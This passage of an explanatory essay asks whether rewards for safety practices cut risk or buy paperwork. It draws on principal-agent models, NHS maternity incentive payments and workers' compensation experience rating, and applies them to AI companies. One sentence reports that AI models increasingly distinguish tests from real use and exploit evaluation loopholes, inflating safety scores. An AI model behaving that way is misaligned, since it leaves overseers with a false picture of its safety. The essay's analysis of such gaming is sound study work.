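# Whether rewarding safety practices reduces risk or only produces compliance on paper

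## How rewards for safety work and how they can buy paperwork instead

Incentive-based safety governance uses rewards to encourage organisations to be safer. The rewards can be money, legal protection, lighter inspection or public recognition, and they are used alongside the older method of setting rules and punishing those who break them. Governments and insurers have used such rewards in workplaces, hospitals and the car industry. Some legal scholars and advocates now want to extend them to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, for example through tax credits for safety research or protection from lawsuits for developers who pass an outside assessment.

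There is a sound economic reason to reward safety work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose ground to a less cautious rival. A reward makes up for some of what a company loses by being cautious. But whoever gives the reward can seldom see the risk itself, only a signed policy, a training record, a certificate or a test score. A government that rewards an AI company for its safety practices may therefore reduce the risk, or may only make the company better at displaying the practices. Names for the second result include box-checking, symbolic compliance and superficial compliance, which all mean meeting the documented requirement without reducing the risk behind it.

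### What earns the reward, what the reward is, and who measures

A practice-based scheme rewards an organisation for doing listed things, such as training staff or passing an audit. An outcome-based scheme rewards a measured result, such as fewer recorded injuries. Rewarding a certificate falls between the two, since an assessor has judged a set of practices as a whole. Outcome-based rewards need outcomes that happen often enough to count. A large factory has injuries most years, but an AI company that caused no catastrophe this year may have been careful or lucky, and an outsider cannot tell which from one year's record. Rewards for AI developers therefore tend to be tied to practices, research spending or certificates, where the link to actual risk is weakest.

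The form of the reward matters most when the safety practices turn out to exist only on paper. If the reward was a tax credit or an insurance discount, the payer has wasted a known sum. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, can do more damage because the people the company harms lose part of their claim. Lighter inspection removes visits that might have exposed the problem. The giver loses little by granting prestige, but an undeserved award can mislead customers.

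Someone then has to do the measuring. The company may report on itself, a government inspector may visit, or the company may hire a third-party auditor to check its claims. Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them.

### How a reward can fail

The most familiar failure is box-checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, treats records of how developers built a system as a safety practice only where teams use them to work out problems, and as a symbol where someone fills them in afterwards. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied the attitude behind box-checking at an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. They drew 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and asked the developers, in a workshop, how they would meet them. The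 developers took up the requirements that helped users or their own work, but regarded those that existed for outside verification as box-ticking. The company already held international certificates for information security and AI management, but these had not by themselves made the team aware of what the law required of each product. The study cannot show how common the attitude is, because it covered one small firm and one of the two researchers was the firm's AI governance officer. It is still a useful warning for reward schemes, because they have to require verification.

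With gaming, by contrast, the number is accurate but the inference drawn from it is wrong. Rothstein's *Holding Accountability to Account*, a review of performance incentives across many fields, lists several kinds, including "cream-skimming", or choosing easy cases to improve one's average. AI adds an unusual kind. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could earn a reward for good test results that overstate a model's safety, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat.

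Some people cheat to earn rewards. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whose school caught her in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. In workplaces, the usual form of false reporting is claims suppression, which means using pressure or persuasion to stop workers from reporting real injuries or getting compensation for them. Outcome-based rewards are especially vulnerable to it because the records look the same whether an injury was concealed or prevented.

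A reward can also draw effort away from risks it doesn't cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's industrial example, a worker paid by the piece produces more but neglects the shared machines. An AI company rewarded for testing its models against biological misuse might similarly move engineers off protecting those models from theft. This could happen without anyone lying or filling in an empty form, and the risk of biological misuse may really have fallen.

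Finally, the standard behind the reward can become outdated. Some rules decide how much risk management a model needs by how much computing power was used to train it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Tying money to a threshold or a listed method makes the problem worse, because a firm that adopts a better method not on the list may lose the payment.

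### A firm with two kinds of effort

Economists study these problems as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort. The early models dealt mainly with luck. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) traces how the theory moved on to agents with several tasks, and then to distorted and manipulated measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's article was the turning point. Its central observation is that when an agent has several tasks, pay both makes the agent work harder and directs the agent's attention among them.

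One of their results concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under those assumptions, the best linear contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind financial risk, because any bonus would lead the builder to focus entirely on the deadline. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, similarly concluded that pay based on something other than the principal's real objective will not generally produce the best effort, and that the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

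A small model on the same lines puts numbers on the danger. A firm divides its effort between real safety, *e*, and presentation, *p*, which covers whatever makes the firm look safe without making it safer. The firm values each unit of real safety at *v* even without a scheme, since accidents cost it money and its staff care. A regulator cannot observe *e* and pays the firm *w* for each point of a score, *e + g·p*, where *g* is the number of points that a unit of presentation earns. The firm's cost depends only on its total effort, so it maximises

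(*w + v*)*e* + *g·w·p* − ½(*e + p*)²

A unit of real safety brings the firm *w + v*, and a unit of presentation brings *g·w*. Both add equally to the cost, so the firm puts all its effort into whichever brings more. It stops where the cost of one more unit, *e + p*, equals that return. Let *v* be 2 and *g* be 1.5:

| Reward per point (*w*) | Return on real safety | Return on presentation | Real safety (*e*) | Presentation (*p*) | Score |
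|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

A reward of 3 raises the firm's real safety from 2 to 5. Raising the reward to 5 more than doubles the score, but real safety falls to zero. Anyone who judged the scheme by its scores would call the increase a success, even though the firm is now less safe than it was without the scheme and the regulator's bill has risen from 15 to 56.25.

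The firm switches when the two returns are equal, at *w = v/(g − 1)*, which here is 4. If better auditing cut *g* from 1.5 to 1.2, the regulator could pay up to 10 per point before the firm switched, and if *g* were 1 or less, the firm would never switch. A firm that cares twice as much about safety, with *v* at 4, does not switch until the reward reaches 8. A reward between 4 and 8 can therefore improve safety at this firm while causing the less concerned firm to switch to paperwork.

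The collapse is sudden because the model assumes that both kinds of effort draw on one common pool. In many companies, engineers do the safety work and a compliance office writes the documents. If each kind of effort had its own cost, ½*e*² and ½*p*², a reward of 5 would produce 7 units of real safety and 7.5 of presentation, so the regulator would pay for a lot of paperwork but also get more safety. Real organisations lie somewhere between these two cases, and one can find out how far the same people do both jobs. The model also leaves out luck. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk, and the model includes only distortion. The firm faces no penalty for getting caught and no unrewarded hazards. Because *v* never changes, the model also rules out by assumption the possibility that firms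 learn to care about safety by being rewarded for it.

### Symbolic compliance without cheating

The firm in the model acts deliberately, but sociologists of law have described how the same result can arise even when everyone is sincere. The sociologist Lauren Edelman began to develop this account in a 1992 article on American civil rights law. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, which left organisations to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. They responded with visible structures such as written policies, complaint procedures and training programmes. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that many of these structures were largely symbolic, and that lawyers and judges then adopted the managers' understanding of compliance, bringing it into the law.

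*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more inclined to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of antidiscrimination policies and structures. They deferred most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on unobservable attributes of the organisation. A related analysis, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, links this uncritical reasoning to employers' advantage in court. Court opinions do not measure discrimination, so neither study can establish how much of it the policies prevented. But the finding about unobservable attributes applies worryingly well to safety, where an assessor must often judge an organisation's culture from its documents.

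*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) applies the same suspicion to rewards. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines let a convicted company reduce its fine by up to 60% if it had an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec objects that a company can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective programme, while a court looking back after an offence has great difficulty telling whether the programme worked. She found only three large studies that systematically tested programmes of the recommended kind, and none supported the idea that they deter illegal conduct. The most recent compared companies' programmes with their violations of workplace-safety law over time. It found no reduction in violations, and companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeat violations.

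That last correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company in repeated trouble has good reason to build a compliance programme afterwards. The absence of any measured benefit is stronger evidence. Krawiec grants that most managers probably want to prevent violations. She is partly worried for them, because under such a rule even a well-run company must pay for the expected structures, whether or not they do any good, in case something goes wrong.

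### The case for rewards

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, makes the opposing case about AI companies. On this view, the companies already have plenty of money, so the purpose of a reward is to influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or block of computing time. Every American AI company has people who already want more safety work, and a reward strengthens their position. A reward can also foster a culture that guides what people do when no inspector is watching. Orders and fines have little effect on that behavior.

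Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can create lasting habits. Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, followed 279 organisations and found that changes in American employment law led them to set up safety and personnel departments. Managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and defended them as good business. The departments had become part of how the companies ran, though their survival doesn't show that accidents fell. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government compliance reviews seemed better able than lawsuits to bring about lasting change in organisations, depending on the regulatory climate. Those reviews were inspections, not rewards, and they suggest that habits form more readily when outsiders check.

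Arbel responds to the concern about gaming by arguing that AI companies already have every reason to spend on making their models more capable, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to that purpose would make no economic sense and would risk their reputation. The two-effort model partly supports this, since small rewards do raise real safety in it. But the reply addresses diverted money, whereas paperwork is tempting because it is cheap and needs no elaborate scheme. Arbel also holds that a company cannot reliably fake prestige, but that depends on who awards it and on what evidence. Krawiec counts legitimacy in the eyes of the market among the things companies gain from cosmetic programmes.

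### Telling real change from paperwork

Arbel cites a federal recognition programme whose member worksites have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. The figure could reflect a selection effect, in which worksites that are already safer are more likely to join. The treatment effect is the change the programme itself causes. If a factory would have had ten injuries this year without the programme and has eight with it, the treatment effect is two fewer injuries. Nobody can observe the same factory with and without the programme in the same year, so researchers have to estimate the missing number from other factories.

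A common way to estimate a scheme's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among participants with the change among similar non-participants. If injuries per thousand workers fall from 10 to 6 at firms in a scheme and from 9 to 7 at comparable firms outside it, the estimated effect is a fall of 2, not 4. The estimate holds only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. Assigning firms to a scheme at random makes that assumption more credible, but few governments do so.

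Neither method corrects false data. If participants simply stop recording injuries, both difference-in-differences and a randomised trial will show a large treatment effect. Convincing evidence therefore also needs an outcome that the rewarded organisation does not control, such as hospital admissions, unannounced inspections or tests by a laboratory that the organisation did not choose. Researchers can also compare harms that are easy to hide with harms that are hard to hide. If recorded sprains drop sharply but deaths and amputations do not, under-reporting is a likely explanation, though such severe injuries are rare and a study needs many workplaces to detect a change in them. It also helps to track risks that the rewards don't cover, and to check which practices continue after the payments end.

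AI developers have so far provided little data on actual harm, which would make it hard to compare the harm caused by companies inside and outside a reward scheme. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring made it difficult to judge how well current practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies apply them.

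## Payments to English hospitals for ten maternity safety actions

England has paid hospitals for maternity safety practices since 2018, long enough to compare what the hospitals declared with what inspectors found on the wards. National Health Service (NHS) hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies that each run one or more sites. The trusts pay into a shared insurance fund that compensates patients for negligent care. NHS Resolution, which operates the fund, has a strong financial reason to reduce birth injuries. It estimates the total cost of harm from clinical negligence at £4.9 billion in 2024/25 and attributes £2.5 billion of that to maternity. Its Maternity Incentive Scheme rewards ten safety practices through the price trusts pay for insurance.

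### How a trust earns its money back

Each year a trust pays an extra 10% on the maternity part of its insurance contribution, as a kind of deposit. Its staff gather evidence on ten "safety actions", and its board then declares how many the trust has met. In an early statement, NHS Resolution required the chief executive and the board to sign off the declaration after discussing it with the local body that commissions the trust's services. A trust that declares all ten gets the extra 10% back, plus a share of what other trusts have forfeited. If it declares nine, it loses the extra 10% and can only apply for a smaller, capped sum to help it improve.

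*Seven lessons for financial incentivisation schemes in healthcare* (Martin, Akdur and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions for the scheme's seventh year. Action 1 is to review babies' deaths with a national review tool, and action 2 is to submit data to the national maternity dataset. Action 5 requires the trust to demonstrate "an effective system" for planning its midwifery workforce. Action 7 is to listen to women and families and design services with them. Action 8 covers training, including a one-day session for the different professions together, and action 10 requires the trust to report every qualifying case to national investigators.

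The scheme rewards practices, most of which other national bodies already expected. One official told Martin and colleagues that it does not create actions and only adds a financial incentive to existing ones. By the fifth year, the ten actions included more than 170 smaller conditions that a trust had to satisfy by Martin and colleagues' count, or 155 by NHS Resolution's.

### The gap between nine and ten

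In the sixth year, 2024/25, trusts paid in between £140,000 and £3.86 million each, according to a summary of the results by Patient Safety Learning, a charity. For the trust that paid the most, completing nine actions earned no refund, and completing all ten earned £3.86 million.

Successful trusts also receive a share of the money other trusts forfeit, on top of their own refund, and this bonus shrinks as more trusts succeed. In the first year, 75 trusts declared that they had completed all ten actions and 57 fell short. If every trust had paid in the same amount and NHS Resolution had given out no discretionary money, each successful trust would have received a bonus worth 76% of its payment. In the sixth year, 102 trusts succeeded and 18 fell short. On the same assumptions, the bonus would have been only 18%, so by then most of the incentive was the refund.

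An all-or-nothing threshold penalises trusts that are good but not perfect. A trust with an independent 95% chance of meeting each action would meet all ten in only about 60% of years. Some of the misses are partly outside its control, since a local shortage of midwives can stop it from carrying out a sound staffing plan.

One argument for the threshold is that if trusts were paid for each action separately, they could complete the easy ones and leave the rest. Martin and colleagues found that the threshold did protect actions that trusts might otherwise have put off, such as designing services with the women who use them. But it also led trusts to give whichever action was holding up their refund more priority than its effect on safety justified. One interviewee's trust had to update 11 clinical guidelines for action 6, and it moved them ahead of other overdue guidelines that could also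 have been safety issues.

Some trusts that were far from meeting all ten actions decided that the refund was not worth the work and wrote off their payment. Trusts that fell short could still apply for discretionary money, and NHS Resolution's *The Maternity Incentive Scheme Evaluation* reports only six occasions on which one did not. NHS Resolution has allocated £47.2 million of this money. However, applying takes much less effort than meeting the missing actions, so some trusts that applied may still have stopped trying for full compliance.

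The threshold also gives boards a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Suppose a board is sure of nine actions, but the evidence on the tenth is ambiguous. If it declares nine, the trust can apply for discretionary money. If it declares ten, the trust gets the full refund and the bonus. If a later check overturns that declaration, the trust repays the money and can then apply for discretionary money. As long as repayment is the only penalty, the trust can't lose money by declaring ten, however good the checks are. But boards also risk public embarrassment, and NHS Resolution may report a failure of governance to other NHS authorities.

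### Declarations that proved false

In the first prominent case, Lovett (2020) reported in *Shropshire maternity scandal* that Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital Trust would repay £963,391 it had received for declaring compliance with all ten actions in 2018. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, was inspecting the trust when the money arrived. It later rated both the trust and its maternity services inadequate, the lowest rating. The trust's chief executive said it had lacked enough evidence of full compliance.

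The trust's own reassessment shows that its 2018 declaration was false. The trust was already the main subject of an inquiry into the deaths of dozens of babies, but those deaths cannot show that the declaration was false because they occurred between 1979 and 2017, before the scheme began.

A year later, The Independent's *Hospitals forced to repay millions* (2021) reported that seven trusts, including Shrewsbury and Telford, had to return a total of £8.5 million for the scheme's first two years. East Kent Hospitals owed £2.1 million of this, though KentOnline later put the figure at £2.36 million. By then the Care Quality Commission was prosecuting East Kent over the death of a baby, Harry Richford, in 2017. His grandfather, Derek Richford, said that the trust had declared ten actions two years running when the true number was six, and had confirmed the wrong figures when NHS Resolution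 asked it to check them. A loose reading of one ambiguous condition could explain declaring one action too many, but is much less likely to explain declaring four too many.

Errors of this size continued. Patient Safety Learning's *Trusts lose out on cash after safety 'mis-declarations'* reports that NHS Resolution withheld rebates from three trusts in 2022. One of them, University Hospitals Sussex, was formed by a merger of two organisations, one of which had wrongly declared five actions and the other seven.

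Leeds Teaching Hospitals had to return the most. According to BBC News' *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care*, it declared all ten actions for two years in a row and received £4,887,084. In June 2025 the Care Quality Commission rated its maternity care inadequate and warned of a "significant risk" to women and babies. New Statesman (2025) adds that the inspection substantiated concerns that families and whistleblowing staff had held for several years. NHS Resolution then asked the trust to review its declarations, and the review found that it had not met all the standards. Leeds repaid the full sum, did not explain how the error happened, and received £2.1 million in discretionary money to help it comply. It may have ended up no worse off financially than if it had declared honestly.

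BBC News also cites a July 2025 analysis by NHS Resolution showing that 24 trusts had repaid money over the first four years, 18 of them more than once. The 24 make up nearly one in five of the trusts that took part at the start. The repeat repayments do not prove that trusts carried on making false claims after being caught, because a single review can overturn several years of declarations together, as happened at Leeds.

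Care Quality Commission inspectors judge the care that women receive, while most of the ten actions concern systems for planning, training and reporting. A trust's board could therefore truthfully declare that all ten were complete even if the trust deserved a poor rating. At Shrewsbury and Leeds the declarations were wrong, which is a simpler failure that better checking can fix.

### Checking the boards' word

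At the launch, trusts largely certified their own compliance. HFMA's *Maternity safety*, an article for NHS finance staff, describes the ten actions as otherwise similar to an older set of maternity risk standards. From early on, NHS Resolution compared some declarations with outside data, including the national records of babies' deaths. It later introduced external verification for actions 1, 2 and 10, and a procedure for reviewing declarations it had already accepted.

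National databases make those three actions comparatively easy to verify. Reviews of deaths, monthly data returns and reported cases are all recorded outside the hospital, and the people checking them work for national bodies that the trust did not choose. There is no comparable record of whether a board listens to families or whether its system for planning midwife numbers is effective.

NHS Resolution credits the checks with making declarations more accurate. Over time, fewer re-checks led to a trust losing an action it had claimed, and external verification raised more scores than it lowered. In the sixth year, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, verification upgraded 18 trusts and downgraded none. An upgraded trust had claimed too little, which a board trying to cheat would not do, so a good part of the error in both directions probably came from confusion over complicated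 rules.

The absence of downgrades is less reassuring. The same summary gives better data and "supportive validation processes" as possible explanations. Leeds had falsely declared full compliance in that round, and checks against databases did not expose this. NHS Resolution asked for the review only after inspectors had visited the wards and published their findings.

### The Cambridge evaluation

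In March 2026 NHS Resolution published an evaluation of the scheme's first six years, for which it had commissioned independent research from The Healthcare Improvement Studies (THIS) Institute at the University of Cambridge. Clark's *NHS Resolution Maternity Incentive Scheme report* describes an analysis of compliance data from 120 trusts and interviews with 35 people. According to THIS Institute, the data analysis used a regression that predicts a yes-or-no result while allowing for lasting differences between trusts. It examined which actions best predicted full compliance and how often trusts stayed compliant or returned to compliance after falling short. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Martin and colleagues interviewed 17 people who helped run the scheme nationally and 18 who dealt with it locally.

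The share of trusts achieving all ten actions rose from 53% in the first year to 84% in the sixth (Martin and colleagues give 75 of 132 trusts and 102 of 120, or 57% and 85%). It then rose to 90% in 2025/26, according to NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Trusts that had met an action tended to keep meeting it, and Clark suggests that they had built lasting systems instead of relying on quick fixes. That is plausible, but boards that simply repeated the previous year's declaration would produce the same pattern, and East Kent did repeat a false declaration.

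Almost everyone agreed that the money got trust boards' attention. One national interviewee called it a "fantastic lever", and Clark reports that maternity staff sometimes used the scheme to win funding for people and equipment that their trusts might otherwise have refused. Arbel hopes rewards would work the same way in AI companies, by strengthening the people who already want more safety work. Local interviewees were less sure that a board's interest consistently led to practical support.

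Interviewees also criticised the administrative work involved. One called it "an industry of producing information" that took the place of keeping people safe. Another described taking an experienced midwife away from patients to do the administration. A third counted more than 380 lines of compliance from various national bodies, which the scheme was supposed to simplify but had added to. Nobody reported deliberate gaming. One interviewee did not believe that people lied but found their interpretation of the actions "a little loose at times", and saw a lot of pressure on trusts to declare full compliance.

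These interviews are good evidence of what it was like to work under the scheme, but they don't reliably show how common a problem was. NHS Resolution paid for the research and helped to find the participants, which may have kept some critics away, and few people will tell a researcher that their own trust cheated. The complaints about paperwork are more credible because local staff made them in a study that the scheme's operator had commissioned.

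NHS Resolution also found no association between the size of a trust's payment and its compliance, which it takes to mean that large and small trusts have an equal chance of complying. The finding is also relevant to how much the money itself matters, because the biggest payment in the sixth year was about 28 times the smallest, yet trusts with more money at stake did no better. But bigger trusts have bigger budgets, so the payments may have mattered about equally to their boards.

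### Why the evaluation could not find an effect on babies

The evaluation found some correlation between compliance and national trends such as stillbirth and neonatal death rates, but it was not statistically significant. NHS Resolution attributes this mainly to high compliance, which left little variation to study, and the arithmetic supports that explanation.

Chance alone makes the stillbirth rate in any group of trusts vary from year to year, and it varies more in a small group. The table gives the smallest difference in this rate between compliant and non-compliant trusts that would be significant at the usual 5% level with one year of data. The calculation assumes 120 trusts with 5,000 births each and a stillbirth rate of 3.9 per 1,000, the 2023 figure for England reported in *Is England making progress to improve maternity care?* (Kumpunen and Best, 2026).

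| Trusts meeting all ten | Trusts falling short | Smallest significant difference in stillbirth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 8% |
| 102 | 18 | 11% |
| 108 | 12 | 14% |

England's stillbirth rate fell from 4.4 to 3.9 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2023, which is also about 11%. So with compliance at its sixth-year level, a single year's comparison could detect the effect of meeting the ten actions only if it were at least as large as the effect of everything that happened in English maternity care over those eight years. Detection is even harder in practice because trusts serve populations with very different risks. For action 2, no comparison was possible in the sixth year because every trust met it.

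Pooling several years helps, and the early years had more variation because the trusts were split roughly in half between compliant and non-compliant. But those were also the years of East Kent and Shrewsbury. If some trusts in the compliant group had not done what they declared, the comparison would understate the difference between the groups and could miss a real benefit.

Even a clear difference in outcomes between trusts that met all ten actions and those that didn't could have been a selection effect, since well-run trusts are more likely both to meet the actions and to deliver babies safely. The scheme also covered trusts across England from the start, so there was no group of non-participants for a difference-in-differences comparison. NHS Resolution could have learned much more by phasing the scheme in and choosing by lottery which trusts started first.

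The Cambridge researchers also asked two narrower questions, each comparing one action with the result most expected from it. For action 8, on training, they looked at claims for brachial plexus injuries, in which a difficult birth damages the nerves between a baby's neck and arm. Good training in handling such births should prevent some of these injuries. The researchers could describe the national pattern of claims and see whether it changed in line with the scheme. Clark says it is still too early to tell, because families take a long time to bring these claims. NHS Resolution says in its annual report that claims in general can arrive many years after an incident and represent only a fraction of incidents. In any case, a fall in claims would not have shown whether the training had caused it.

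For action 5, the question was whether the midwifery workforce became more stable after the scheme began, and whether it was more stable in trusts that met the action. This outcome has the advantage of appearing quickly. NHS Resolution reports a "modest improvement" in the stability of the maternity workforce nationally over the period, but does not credit the scheme for it. Stability also does not measure safety, or even whether a trust has enough staff. A trust can plan its workforce well on paper but be unable to hire. Kumpunen and Best cite the 2024 NHS staff survey, in which only 19% of midwives felt that their organisation had enough people for them to do their job properly.

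Nationally, the neonatal death rate fell from 2.0 per 1,000 live births in 2010 to 1.4 in 2023, but maternal deaths are now 20% more common than in 2009–11. Kumpunen and Best put the rate of brain injury in newborns, the main harm the scheme was meant to prevent, at 4.25 per 1,000 live births in 2012 and 4.18 in 2021, when the national series ended.

### The redesign and the Amos investigation

NHS Resolution had begun cutting the paperwork before the evaluation came out, reducing the smaller conditions from 155 to 84 in the sixth year. For the eighth year, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027, NHS Resolution's *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* (2026) cuts them to 36 and merges the ten actions into six: workforce, training, learning from reviews and investigations, the voice of service users, bundles of recommended care, and oversight by the board. It also moves operational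 detail into guidance and gives trusts more freedom in how they show that they meet a standard.

This should return some midwives to patient care, but it may also make declarations harder to check. Martin and colleagues thought ambiguity in the detailed requirements was one reason declarations were unreliable, and a less detailed standard leaves more to interpretation. The reliability of declarations will therefore depend heavily on the new forms of assurance that NHS Resolution is developing, including reviews by other trusts and by service users, who could look at the maternity unit instead of its paperwork. For now, a trust still qualifies by submitting a declaration from its board, this time by 2 March 2027 (Weightmans, *NHS Resolution publishes evaluation of Maternity Incentive Scheme*). The Cambridge report had also suggested holding trusts to account for how they spend the refunds,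 according to Senior, Hillyer and Claffey (2026), in *THIS Institute study shapes reforms for the eighth year*.

In June 2026, a few months after 90% of trusts had achieved full compliance, Baroness Amos published a national investigation into maternity and neonatal care. NHS England's accompanying letter to trusts, *Publication of Baroness Amos’ independent investigation into maternity and neonatal services*, describes "failings and harm experienced by women, babies and families" and sets out ten urgent actions. Some of these actions, such as listening to women and having the board oversee safety, overlap with what the scheme had rewarded for years.

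The investigation did not test the scheme, so its findings do not show that the scheme failed. Amos was looking for national, systemic problems, and HSJ's *Baroness Amos publishes initial maternity review report* quotes her saying that the local investigations would not formally assess any trust's performance. Several of the urgent actions, such as those on telephone triage and home births, are largely outside the ten that the scheme paid for. Care might also have been worse without the scheme. The contrast does show, however, that a compliance rate of 90% does not mean nine in ten maternity services are safe.

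Inspection ratings allow a closer comparison, because they cover individual units and the trusts do not control them. In 2022 the Care Quality Commission began a programme to inspect every hospital maternity service that it had not visited since 2021. O'Flynn, writing for Channel 4, compared the results for 130 units with their previous ratings and found that 34 had dropped by one grade and 15 by two. Declared compliance was rising over the same period. The programme did not single out units under suspicion, so biased selection is unlikely to explain the drop, but stricter inspectors or staff shortages after the pandemic could account for much of it. A better test would compare the ratings of units whose trusts declared compliance with all ten actions in the same year with the ratings of the rest.

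## Insurance discounts and bonuses for fewer recorded injuries

NHS Resolution paid hospitals for the actions they took, and could not show whether fewer babies came to harm. Workers' compensation insurance, which covers medical care and lost wages for people hurt at work, has long tied money to injury results. Under experience rating, an employer's premium rises or falls with its own record of injury claims. Some Canadian provinces also give rebates to firms that pass a safety audit, but a firm can earn an experience-rating discount without anyone checking its safety practices.

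### How a claim changes the premium

An insurer usually groups an employer with firms that have similar risks, starts from the group's base rate, and adjusts it for the employer's own claims. For example, a sawmill with an annual payroll of $4 million and a base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll has a standard premium of $120,000 a year. If the rules allow an adjustment of up to a third in either direction, the mill could pay as little as $80,000 after several years with few claims and as much as $160,000 after several years with many.

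A single claim can raise a small firm's premiums by more than the amount of the claim. Neuhauser, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an employer just large enough for experience rating to apply, for which one claim of $3,700 raises premiums by $12,000 over three years. If a $5,000 machine guard would have prevented the injury, it would have cost the employer less than the premium increase.

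| What the employer does | Injury happens? | Extra premium | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the worker claims | Yes | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Installs the guard | No | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Pays the worker's $3,700 privately | Yes | $0 | $3,700 | $3,700 |
| Pressures the worker not to claim | Yes | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The insurer receives no claim in the last three cases, so preventing the injury and hiding it save the employer the same $12,000. Hiding it is cheaper at first, but the guard keeps preventing injuries for years. An employer that hides injuries has to get each injured worker to stay quiet, and it loses production every time someone is hurt. Suppressing claims may also be illegal. The choice therefore depends partly on how much prevention costs and how often regulators catch offenders.

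Employers also have legal ways to reduce the cost of an injury after it happens. They can dispute the claim, or give the injured worker light duties to avoid recording lost time. Such claims management is not always bad for workers, since light duties can help someone stay in a job, but it does not prevent further injuries.

### What happened to claims

Emile Tompa, a labour economist at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, has worked on two systematic reviews. The first, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) reached the same grade with newer research. It drew on six studies of the introduction of experience rating and seven of its strength.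 "Moderate" here describes the number, quality and consistency of the studies, not the size of the effect. The 2007 review also covered enforcement, which had the best support of the policies it reviewed, with strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries at the firms that receive them.

Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012) object in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* that many of the statistical studies drew large conclusions from proxy measures. These studies usually measure injuries by counting claims, so an employer that suppresses claims appears to have improved safety.

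In 2004 Ontario substantially strengthened experience rating for all firms. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 on seven measures, including lost-time claims, days on benefit and permanent impairments. All seven fell after the change, but the falls followed longer-running trends, and there was no comparison group because the change applied to every firm. They also found that the strength of experience rating was associated with only some of the outcomes, and only in some periods, which made them suspect that firms were concentrating on managing claims and costs. Claims management could produce this uneven pattern because managers have reason to focus on the most expensive categories, whereas safer equipment should reduce most of the kinds of injury it affects.

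The Institute for Work & Health's earlier *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) reported that the Ontario scheme seemed to direct employers' attention to what happens after an accident. Firms that faced larger premium adjustments had fewer lost-time claims but more claims with no lost time. They also had more denied claims, and more workers with a permanent impairment who had officially lost no time from work. The most telling sign was that more of their claims reopened after the period in which the cost counted against the firm, which better prevention would not explain.

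The timing of the reward seems to matter too. Ontario adjusted premiums at the end of each year through rebates and surcharges that could be large, while British Columbia adjusted them gradually, based on a firm's longer record. *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (Institute for Work & Health, 2016) reports that Tompa's team compared 13,000 firms in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia over five years. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. Tompa thought gradual adjustment might make a short burst of aggressive claims management less tempting, but might also discourage firms from buying expensive equipment, because the discount would take years to cover the cost.

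Defenders of experience rating can point to evidence with a better comparison group. Neuhauser estimated that extending it to smaller employers would reduce their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and called this "a safety effect, not a reporting effect". More recently, WCIRB, the rating bureau for California's insurers, used over a decade of employers' records to compare newly rated firms with unrated firms of similar size and industry. Three years after the first rating, claim frequency had fallen by 17% more among the newly rated firms. This is stronger evidence that experience rating had an effect than Ontario's before-and-after figures. But firms become eligible by growing past a threshold, and growing firms may differ from others in ways that size and industry do not capture. The bureau also counted claims rather than injuries, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting.

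### How many injuries employers keep out of the records

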